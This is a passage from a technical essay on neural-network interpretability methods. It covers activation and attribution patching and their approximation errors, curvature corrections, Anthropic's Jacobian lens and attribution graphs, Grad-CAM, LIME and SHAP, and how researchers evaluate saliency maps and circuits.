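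They also suggest moving an altered activation back to the nearest mixture of natural ones and checking whether the effect survives. In their own example, this removes the effect in the fourth row of the table. But the test is less decisive than it appears, because an effect can disappear when the test produces another unnatural activation. Here the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A activations. Its total is zero, and the network would not put it in class A either.

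Researchers can also train the intervention to stay close to natural activations. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for distance from the average natural activation with the desired properties. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. In an artificial dataset, the penalty cut one measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and interventions that stayed closer tended to work better on new classes. The penalty reduces the risk of opening a hidden pathway, but even a small departure from the natural range can still open one.

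### The same problem in optogenetics

Optogenetics has a similar problem with artificial synchrony. A flash of light can make all the light-sensitive neurons in its path fire almost at once. These neurons may each be active during normal behaviour, but rarely all at the same moment. A downstream area that responds strongly to simultaneous input may then react in a way it otherwise never would, much as unit 3 did. If the animal moves, the experimenter has shown that this burst can cause the movement, but not that the animal normally produces the movement this way.

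Unnatural activity in a brain usually has unnatural timing, while in a transformer it has an unnatural combination of values in a vector. It is much easier to detect in the transformer, because a researcher can measure how far the altered activation is from ordinary ones and look for units that are active only after the intervention. Neuroscientists can use weaker or more varied stimulation, or activate a single neuron as Chettih and Harvey did, but they usually have to judge from incomplete recordings whether the brain could have produced the resulting pattern by itself.

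## How gradients estimate the effect of a perturbation, and how far they err

Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for each part tested. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch on a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers therefore often estimate the results from gradients. The simplest such estimate is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models.

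### From a gradient to an estimate

Let a be a part's activation in the run that the experimenter wants to alter, and a + δ its activation in the other run. M(a) is the output the experimenter measures, such as the difference between two logits, when the part has activation a and the later layers respond normally. The real effect of the patch is

effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching assumes that M changes at a constant rate all the way from a to a + δ, which gives

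estimate = (gradient of M at a) × δ

If the activation is a list of numbers, we estimate the effect by multiplying each number's gradient by its change and adding up the results. With gradients of 0.5 and −1 and changes of 2 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The saving comes from backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients during training. It works backwards through the layers from the output, and a single backward pass gives the gradient of one output with respect to every activation in the network. Two ordinary runs supply the activations, so three passes are enough to estimate the effect of patching each part. Backpropagation adds up all the routes from each part to the output, so it estimates the part's total influence.

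An accurate estimate only reproduces the effect the real patch would have had, so if the patch pushes the network into a state that never occurs naturally, the estimate has the same problem.

### When the gradient changes along the way

Suppose the output depends on one activation according to the rule

M(a) = 2a − 3 × max(0, a − 1)

M rises at a rate of 2 until a reaches 1, then falls at a rate of 1. Moving a from 0 to 2 therefore changes M from 0 to 1. The gradient at 0 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a change of 2 × 2 = 4. Patching in the opposite direction gives an estimate with the wrong sign. Moving a from 2 to 0 lowers M by 1, but the gradient at 2 is −1, so attribution patching predicts a rise of (−1) × (−2) = 2.

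Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line between the two activations:

estimate = (average gradient between a and a + δ) × δ

In the example, the gradient is 2 for half the path and −1 for the other half. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct. This works for any function of this kind because adding up the tiny changes along a path gives the total change. In practice, researchers average over a limited number of points, each of which requires another forward and backward pass.

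A different remedy is to stay at the starting point and measure the curvature there, which is the rate at which the gradient itself is changing (M″, the second derivative):

estimate = M′(a) × δ + ½ × M″(a) × δ²

This correction doesn't help in the example, because M is a straight line around 0 and its curvature there is zero. It would help with a function that bends gradually, such as 2a − 0.75a². Like M, this function is 0 with a gradient of 2 at a = 0, and it is 1 at a = 2. Its curvature is −1.5, so the correction is ½ × −1.5 × 4 = −3, which lowers the estimate from 4 to 1.

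| Change in output as a goes from 0 to 2 | Kinked function | Smooth function |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Average gradient along the path | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient and curvature at 0 | 4 | 1 |

Attribution patching also fails if the gradient at the starting point is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that this rules out KL divergence, a popular measure of how far the patched network's predictions are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero without a patch and can never be negative, so the unpatched network is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero and every part would therefore get a score of zero.

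### Poor estimates that find the right circuits

Syed and colleagues used attribution patching to recover circuits, the small sets of components and connections that carry out a particular task. They applied it to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, then ranked the edges by the average size of their estimated effects and kept those at the top. They checked how well the results matched circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks: naming the recipient of a gift, completing a date with a later year, and filling in the documentation of a Python function.

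ACDC is an automated search that patches edges directly, instead of estimating their effect from gradients, and discards those that make little difference. On average over three tasks, the gradient method separated the circuit's edges from the rest better than ACDC did, although a version of ACDC that used KL divergence did better on one task.

This is surprising because the estimates were inaccurate. The model for the documentation task was small enough for the researchers to patch the edges directly, and the estimates agreed only weakly with the real effects (R² = 0.27). The largest estimates were too high. When the researchers moved one of these edges gradually from its activation in one run to that in the other, the output changed less with each step, so extrapolating from the gradient at the start overestimated the total change.

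The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. This shallow slope mostly reflects scatter, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are. The slope of an ordinary best-fit line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spreads, here those of the real and estimated effects. The correlation is √0.27, or about 0.52, so the two spreads must have been almost equal. The largest estimates were too high, however.

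Weak estimates can still find a circuit because the method only has to rank the important edges above the unimportant ones. Take six edges with these invented values:

| Edge | Real effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 12 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

R² is only 0.30, mainly because the estimate for B is three times too high. But the three highest estimates belong to the three edges that matter, so keeping those edges would recover the circuit exactly.

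The comparison with ACDC measured how well each method recovered circuits that people had found, not how well it predicted the effects of patches. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect, so even an exact list of patching effects might not have received a perfect score. ACDC doesn't produce such a list. It tests each edge after discarding others, so an early mistake can affect later decisions. On the documentation task, running ACDC on the edges that the gradient method had kept gave better results than the gradient method alone. This suggests using gradients to draw up a shortlist and real patches to check it.

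### Important parts that gradients miss

If gradients are used only to make a shortlist, overestimates do little harm, because testing the shortlisted parts with real patches will reveal them, but an underestimated part may never reach the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these false negatives and designed a fix for each in an improved method called AtP\*.

One cause is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can draw on, then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. When one token's score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1 and barely changes when the scores change slightly.

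Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, and one token's attention score is 8 higher than the other's. Its attention weight is 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or 0.9997. If a patch to the query removes this lead, the weight falls to 0.5. But the gradient of the weight with respect to the lead is only about 0.0003 at the starting point, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.003 and makes the query appear to have almost no effect on the head's attention.

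The repair is to recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what follows:

estimate = (new weights − old weights) × (gradient of M with respect to the weights)

This captures the full drop from 0.9997 to 0.5, so only the later steps are approximate. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, many of the worst underestimates were for queries and keys whose patches changed attention considerably, and the correction made these underestimates much less common.

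The other cause is cancellation between routes. Suppose a part has a direct effect of 2 on the output and an indirect effect of −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the real effect. This may happen often in language models, since Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers tend to cancel part of each other's output.

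To catch these parts, Kramár and colleagues calculate the estimates once for each layer, blocking the gradient that flows back through that layer, and average their absolute values. Blocking the layer responsible for the −1.8 leaves the direct effect of 2 visible. This takes one extra backward pass per layer. The average no longer estimates total influence, because a part whose effects really do cancel will also score highly. It is acceptable for making a shortlist, but the final ranking should come from real patches.

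The shortlist may still omit important parts, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining parts and use the results to calculate how large an overlooked effect could plausibly be.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, set out to predict which estimates are wrong and to correct them. If M is smooth, the error of attribution patching is

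effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Its entry H(i, j) is the rate at which the gradient for number i in the activation changes as number j changes. To get δᵀHδ, we multiply each entry H(i, j) by the changes in numbers i and j and add up the results. For an activation with a single number, half of this sum is the ½ × M″(a) × δ² from the earlier example.

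The remainder depends on how quickly the curvature changes along the path. If L is an upper limit on that rate, the remainder is at most L × |δ|³ / 6, where |δ| is the length of the change. Halving the change divides the curvature term by 4 and this limit by 8, so curvature accounts for nearly all of the error when the change is small enough.

For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the Hessian has almost 17 million entries, but the correction can be found without calculating them all. Researchers first calculate the gradient and take its dot product with δ, which gives a single number. They then backpropagate through that whole calculation to get Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. The correction is half the dot product of δ and Hδ.

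This correction can overshoot when the patch is large. The researchers then divide the path into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and the correction at the start of each step. This makes the upper bound on the total error shrink as 1/K².

### A warning score

Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction as a warning:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. In the smooth example above, the correction is −3 and the original estimate is 4, so the score is 0.75.

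In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. In GPT-2 small, an attention head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its score was 1.32, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

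The earlier examples show two ways this can go wrong. For the kinked function, the score is zero because there is no curvature at the starting point, so an estimate four times too high looks reliable. For the saturated attention head, the score is about 4, a clear warning that the estimate is unreliable, but the corrected estimate is a fall of 0.013, still far from the real fall of 0.5. Recalculating the attention weights gives a much better estimate in that case.

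The error formula doesn't strictly apply to the kinked function, because it assumes that the curvature changes at a limited rate. Many artificial units have a kink at zero, but the language models in this study use smooth functions. A smooth function can still bend so sharply that L becomes too large for the limit on the error to be useful. To check the limit, Zhang and Wang estimated L from three points along each path. The resulting limit held for 82% of the cases in GPT-2 and 95% in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Most of the failures in GPT-2 were in its first layer. These failures don't necessarily mean that the network isn't smooth, because three points can easily miss the sharpest bend.

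### Does the error arise at the part or further on?

The paper's main theoretical claim is that most of the error comes from the network's response downstream, not from the part being patched. Let z be the input to a neuron, f the neuron's own curved function, and g everything that happens afterwards, so that M = g(f(z)). The total curvature is

M″ = g′ × f″ + g″ × (f′)²

The first term comes from the neuron's own nonlinearity and the second from nonlinearities further downstream. Zhang and Wang found that the total curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than f″ alone and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Using f″ to correct the estimates produced errors of more than 750%.

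This isn't a fair test of the local explanation, because it leaves out g′, which measures how strongly the output depends on the neuron. The neuron's own curvature, f″, affects the output in proportion to g′, so f″ alone would be a poor guide to the gradient's error even if everything downstream were linear.

Another of their results is evidence against the claim that most of the curvature is downstream of the neuron. Correcting for curvature removed 56–67% of the error when they patched a neuron's input but only 2–7% when they patched its output. A patch to the output skips the neuron's own function, so if most of the curvature were downstream, the correction should have helped in both cases. The claim is more convincing for attention heads, where the correction usually helped even though a head's output doesn't pass through such a function.

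### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with the effects of real patches for 14 combinations of model and task. The next table shows five of these combinations. Each figure is the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Corrections at 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
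|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient's name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), recipient's name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion), facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion), facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Not run |
| Pythia (410 million), recipient's name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

The correction greatly reduced the error in some cases and made little difference in others. In the smaller Pythia model, it more than doubled the error until the researchers divided the path into steps. According to the text, a single correction removes 72–90% of the error for attention heads, but only one of the 14 combinations in the main table improved that much.

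Curvature doesn't seem to explain all of the remaining error. Averaging the gradient over enough points must reproduce the real patch's effect exactly, but for Pythia the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.8% with about 40. Either the output changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or the estimates and the real patches differ for some reason unrelated to curvature.

Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per component for one correction and ten for five steps. They recommend calculating the reliability score for every component and correcting only those it flags, and report that on one task this achieved 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. But the score contains the same Hessian-vector product as the correction, so calculating the score for every component already gives the correction for each one.

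Real patches also seem a better way to check a shortlist of components than correcting their flagged estimates. The correction needs a separate Hessian-vector product for each component's δ, while patching a component directly takes one ordinary run and gives the exact answer. The correction is still useful for understanding why estimates fail. According to Zhang and Wang, a newer method called Guided-AP uses real patches to measure a few components exactly, learns from them how the gradient estimates go wrong, and adjusts the other estimates.

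### Averaging gradients over many prompts

Attribution patching estimates effects for one pair of prompts at a time. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead average gradients over many prompts to estimate how each layer's activations generally affect the output. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, call this method the Jacobian lens and applied it mainly to the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

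Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) the residual stream at the last layer and token t′. For each layer, the lens is

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The fraction is the Jacobian of the final stream with respect to the earlier one. Averaging it over every starting token t, every token t′ at or after t, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each gives one matrix per layer. This is a kind of perturbation map, but only from a layer to the output, so it doesn't show how the parts in between influence one another.

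To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and then convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does at its last layer. The highest-scoring tokens are the words the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later. Each word also has a direction in the residual stream at each layer, and moving the activation in that direction makes the word more likely on average.

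Averaging over prompts is meant to separate a general tendency from how the model uses an activation in one prompt, but it also hides any influence that depends on context. If a direction raises the score of "Paris" by 1 in half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average influence is zero, although it changes the score in every prompt. The average is at least stable, since a lens made from only 10 prompts outperformed two older methods of reading activations as words.

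The tuned lens, one of those older methods, trains a separate table for each layer to predict the model's next word. It predicts that word better than the Jacobian lens does, but it is worse at revealing the steps on the way to an answer. When applied to the middle of a calculation, it tends to show the final result instead of the intermediate step. Similarly, Lueckmann and colleagues found that models that accurately predicted activity in their simulated zebrafish had often learned the wrong connections.

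### Testing the lens by swapping words

A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, and an average of gradients may not describe any particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the lens with interventions. In a swap, they measured how far an activation extended in the directions of two words, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would then have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

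One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

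The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8". Swapping the intermediate words took effect in layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the intermediate words to work out the answer.

They tested whether the lens had found the directions that matter or just some of many that would work. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it, without using the lens, and split this average into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the lens directions at their original values, the answer changed in only 6% of trials. Most of the remainder's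 effect therefore passed through the lens directions in later layers.

### Spanish into French

The most informative swap used short passages in an unnamed language. For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" and "French" in the activations for the accompanying question and gave the model four kinds of task.

| Task | Result of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
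| Answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still correct |

The results were similar for eight passages. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four tasks, so an experimenter who only read activations could not have known that the model used it in just two of them. A direction can strongly influence the output on average yet have no noticeable influence on a particular task.

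The unaffected tasks are a little harder to interpret because the researchers altered only the activations for the question, so the model could still get information from the unaltered passage when it continued the text. In a related experiment on line length, they altered every token. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the model's answer when they asked for the length, but not where it broke the line when it continued the text. When the model was continuing the text, though, the lens had shown almost no numbers, so there was little to swap.

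### Removing what the lens finds

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the lens directions. At each token, they removed the ten most active directions across a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. With the widest band, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Translation, summaries and poetry became much worse. The ablation did much less harm on mathematics problems when the model could write out its working, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

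These interventions are good evidence that the averaged gradients point to directions the model uses, at least for some kinds of reasoning. They don't show that the lens finds all such directions. The lens has directions only for single-token words, so "photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". It also shows little intelligible content in the first third of the network, perhaps because these layers contain nothing of this kind or because a single averaged table is too crude to read them. When the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals or numbers across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, or 101 at double strength. Failures were most common when the original word had barely appeared in the lens.

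### Turning the input up gradually

A gradient also can't show whether a network responds to a stronger input in proportion or switches suddenly from one state to another. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the lens, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing this by presenting a stimulus at increasing strength, such as an image with rising contrast, and comparing layers. Early layers should respond more strongly as the contrast rises, while the lens directions should stay inactive up to a threshold and then switch on. At the threshold, responses across repeated trials should fall into two groups, with few in between.

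Gurnee and colleagues then ran a version of this with words. They replaced the name of a country with a mixture of two names:

mixture = (1 − α) × (numbers representing B) + α × (numbers representing A)

They increased α from 0 to 1 in 40 sentences for each of 16 pairs of countries and measured where each layer's activation lay on the line between its response to pure B and its response to pure A. In early layers, this position changed roughly in proportion to α. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed near one end and then jumped to the other. Even for the most ambiguous mixtures, most individual prompts ended up close to one country or the other.

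The jump is convincing because the researchers aligned each trial to its own threshold before combining the trials. The two groups of prompts are weaker evidence, because pooling prompts with different thresholds produced the same pattern in van Rooyen's simulations.

The experiment also differs from the one that Dehaene and Naccache proposed. It mixes two countries, which are complete, competing alternatives, whereas an image with rising contrast goes from nothing to something. The jump isn't specific to what the lens finds, because it also appeared in the whole activation, where it became sharp only slightly later in the network.

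Dehaene and Naccache had also suggested testing whether holding two things in mind at once causes interference in the model. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model could hold two concepts together, but that its mental arithmetic became moderately worse when it also had to think about something else.

Methods that rely on gradients have difficulty with sudden jumps. On either side of the threshold the response is nearly flat, so the gradient predicts that changing the input will have almost no effect, as with the saturated attention head. Close to the threshold the response is steep, so the gradient greatly overestimates the effect of a large change. The experimenter can't tell from either gradient where the threshold is or how far the response will jump, and so has to vary the real perturbation and measure the response.

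## Why gradients became the usual tool, and where they did not

Gradients have a reputation as the standard tool for studying artificial networks. This may seem odd, because a gradient can give a very poor estimate of a large perturbation's effect, and a researcher with access to a network can perturb any part of it exactly. Usage counts support the reputation only in part. Gradients are the most common way to explain how a network classifies medical images, but other methods are more common for tables of data and for finding important parts inside language models. Researchers generally confirm their findings with direct interventions.

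### Explaining a decision by its inputs

Researchers often want to know which parts of an input led to a decision, such as which pixels made a classifier report a tumour. The simplest gradient method is the saliency map, which shows the gradient of the answer's score with respect to each pixel.

Grad-CAM applies the same idea to a late layer of the network. This layer contains feature maps, each of which records how strongly one pattern is present at each position in the image. To get a map's weight, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over all the positions in that map. It then combines the maps:

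heat at a position = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

A₁ is the activity of the first map at that position and w₁ is its weight. Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.5. On the left of the image their activities are 3 and 1, so the heat is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. On the right they are 0 and 4, which gives −2. Negative values are set to 0, so the heat there is 0 and Grad-CAM would highlight the left side.

LIME and SHAP usually perturb the input instead. LIME makes many random changes to an input, records how the network's output varies, and fits a simple formula that predicts the output from the changes. SHAP estimates the Shapley value of each part of the input, much as Fakhar and Hilgetag did for neurons.

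The review *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) covers 512 articles that applied explanation methods to practical problems. SHAP and LIME were the most common methods for explaining single decisions. Researchers often used them for tabular data, such as patients' test results, but often used Grad-CAM and other gradient methods for images.

Narrower reviews show the same division. Three cover medical images: *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* and *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*. A fourth, *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, covers studies that relate people's habits to their health. The last row of the table comes from *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), for which researchers interviewed experts on language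 technology.

| Material | What the reviewers counted | Gradient methods | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the mouth | 47 studies | 31 (Grad-CAM) | 3 | 1 |
| Three-dimensional medical scans | 32 studies | 21 (Grad-CAM and its relatives) | 2 | Not given |
| Dental images | 76 uses of a method | 36 (Grad-CAM) | 6 | Not given |
| Lifestyle data | 22 studies | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| Language projects | 15 experts | 6 (all kinds) | 8 | 7 |

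The division exists partly because gradient methods only work on models whose output changes smoothly. More than a third of the 512 articles used decision trees or related models, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A small change to an input usually does not change a tree's output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The SHAP counts include methods that don't use perturbation. One version of SHAP calculates Shapley values directly from the structure of a decision tree, and others use gradients. A review that records only "SHAP" doesn't show which version each study used.

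### Finding important parts inside a network

The best available count for language models comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of research that looks inside these models and tries to improve them. They labelled each paper with its main method of finding the relevant parts. Adding up their labels gives approximately these totals:

| Main method | Papers |
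|---|---|
| Measuring how active or how large a part is | 104 |
| Patching or ablation | 58 |
| Training a classifier to read information from activations | 27 |
| Gradients | 16 |
| Converting activations into words | 13 |
| Searching for a circuit | 12 |

By this count, gradients are the main method in only about 7% of the papers. The most common approach is more like recording from a brain than perturbing it or calculating gradients.

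The true gap between perturbation and gradients is probably smaller than 58 papers to 16. Many of the 58 are about steering, which adds a vector to the network without testing the network's parts one by one. Circuit searches often use gradients but are counted in a separate row. Each paper also has only one label, so the gradient count leaves out papers that used gradients only to choose candidates for patching.

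Researchers disagree about which method is standard, perhaps because their tasks differ. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of how language models interpret computer code, describes activation patching as a standard tool. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes a move from patching to gradient-based estimates, which take less compute. This move concerns searches for circuits, where there may be many thousands of connections to test.

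### What a single run can measure

The best-supported explanation for the use of gradients in these searches is that they can save computation. Running the network with one part patched shows how that part affects everything after it. A backward pass from one output shows how sensitive that output is to every earlier part. Which method takes less computation depends on whether there are more parts to test or more outputs to measure.

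Suppose a model has 1,024 attention heads and we want to know how each affects one output. Patching takes 1,024 patched runs plus an ordinary run for each of the two prompts. Attribution patching takes the two ordinary runs and one backward pass. Since a backward pass needs about twice as much computation as an ordinary run, the total is equivalent to about four runs, compared with 1,026 for patching.

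That advantage disappears as the number of outputs grows, because each output needs its own backward pass. The next table shows the computation required, measured in ordinary runs.

| Parts to test | Outputs to measure | Patching | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,026 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 1,026 | 202 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,026 | 2,050 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 22 | 2,050 |

For a complete map like the one of the worm's head, patching would be exact and take less compute than gradients. Its advantage would be even greater when the targets are attention heads, because a patched run records the whole change in a head's output vector, while a backward pass covers only one number.

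The number of outputs affects how practical gradients are. Dixit and colleagues, for example, wanted to know how each of the 1,987 filters in a face-generating network affects every pixel of a picture. Each time they removed filters and generated a face, they could measure the change in all the pixels at once. Gradients would have required a separate backward pass for each of the picture's thousands of pixel values.

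Researchers who study language models usually measure a single number, such as the difference between two logits, so gradients take little compute. A neuroscientist who stimulates one site and records the effects at many others would gain little from backward passes, even if they were possible in a brain.

Patching is also practical when there are few parts to test. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes patching a network that identifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. The network has only 12 MLPs, so the researchers could patch each one separately to find out which ones made it choose "vacuum cleaner" over "rain".

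The amount of computation needed to explain inputs varies just as widely. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran LIME with 5,000 altered copies of each input and integrated gradients with 50 steps. A plain saliency map takes one backward pass. For a small model that predicts from a table, 5,000 runs may take very little time, so computation is less of an obstacle where LIME is popular.

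### Other explanations for the popularity of gradients

The history of the field also supports the explanation that gradients became the usual tool because they require less computation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) recounts that researchers in the 1990s could study small networks by extracting rules from them. When networks grew rapidly in the 2010s, these techniques became impractical, and researchers turned to faster methods such as saliency maps. Experiments that manipulated internal neurons began to attract attention in 2017 and 2018 and became popular in 2020. Networks then grew again, so these experiments required much more computation just as researchers were taking them up.

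Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) give a similar account in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and add that researchers' questions changed. Users of large image classifiers wanted to know why a network had made a particular decision, and researchers needed methods that could answer this at scale. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients came from this period, but so did LIME and SHAP, which don't require gradients.

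Gradients probably also became common because they are convenient, though none of these works tests this explanation. Software for training networks already calculates gradients, and a researcher can obtain them for any activation without training anything new. The same software also makes it fairly easy to overwrite an activation and measure the real effect, so convenience alone can't explain why anyone would prefer an estimate.

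Another explanation is that neuroscientists perturb brains because they have no gradients to calculate. This accounts for neuroscientists' habits but does little to explain why computer scientists, who can use either method, would choose gradients. Habit may still matter, since several of the researchers who have lesioned artificial networks most systematically, including Fakhar, Hilgetag and Kording, came from neuroscience.

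The number of possible combinations is a weaker explanation for the use of gradients than it first appears. As Mueller and colleagues point out, a researcher can test each neuron individually, but *n* neurons have 2ⁿ combinations. This is a good reason to avoid testing every combination, but not to replace single ablations with gradients, because an ordinary gradient also considers each part separately. Zhang and Wang leave interactions between components out of their correction because, by their count, measuring them would require a separate calculation for each pair.

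### Checking saliency maps

A popular method can still give poor explanations, and researchers often don't check whether it does. More than 58% of the 512 articles reviewed in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* did not evaluate their explanations. About 19% used a quantitative measure, and about 8% asked experts in the subject to judge them.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published two influential tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that shows that learning should change a great deal. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

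Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that produces much sharper pictures, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the later layers, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People may have found the maps convincing because the maps traced the outlines of objects, which they would do even if the network had learned nothing about those objects.

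Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on what the network has learned and still highlight the wrong part of the image. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) draws on two earlier surveys that found Grad-CAM to be the most common method in brain imaging, but it reports systematic failures of common tools on brain images and recommends testing methods separately in each field.

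### Checking circuits

Researchers usually judge gradient methods for a network's internal parts by the effects of real interventions. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes such a test on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The researchers ranked the attention heads by importance using several methods, then patched the highest-ranked heads with activations from a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the original performance was left. If a ranking is good, patching only a few heads should remove most of the performance.

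Ranking by gradient size did about as well as ranking at random. Ranking by how consistently the gradients pointed in the same direction across paraphrases did no better than random over most of the range on four of the six tasks. Edge attribution patching did better than both rankings on all six.

This makes sense because attribution patching also accounts for how much the activation differs between the two prompts. A head with a gradient of 5 has no effect if its activation doesn't change, while a head with a gradient of 1 and a change of 3 has an estimated effect of 3. But the paper's own method produced comparable rankings by analysing the pattern of gradients across paraphrases, so there may be more than one way to get useful information from gradients.

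The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and others released in 2025, compares methods on four tasks and five models. In one part, each method ranks a model's connections by how much they matter for a task. The researchers keep only the highest-ranked connections, ablate the rest, and measure how closely the reduced network reproduces the original's behaviour. They repeat this for circuits of different sizes, so that a method's score doesn't depend on a convenient choice of size.

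The methods that did best on MIB were attribution, including versions of attribution patching that average gradients along a path, and mask optimisation, which gradually learns which connections to keep. Mask optimisation also uses gradients, although it runs the network with some connections ablated while it learns. MIB is therefore good evidence that gradients can find useful circuits, and also evidence that researchers regard ablation as the proper test of a circuit.

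A circuit can do well on such a test and still depend on details of the search. Zhang and Wang cite work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, who found that varying the prompts or settings changed the circuits that gradient methods produced. Some of this variation may be real, since a network can use different parts for different prompts, and exact patching would vary for that reason too. Changes caused by the settings are harder to defend, because the network and prompts stay the same.

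### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which use gradients to show how a language model's internal features contribute to one another and to its answer. These graphs come closer to a complete map of influences, but each covers only one prompt.

The researchers first trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, they then fixed the attention weights at their values from the original run, and did the same for the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so a gradient gives every direct contribution exactly. The researchers ran a backward pass from one feature to find what contributed to it,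 then repeated this for the other features in the graph.

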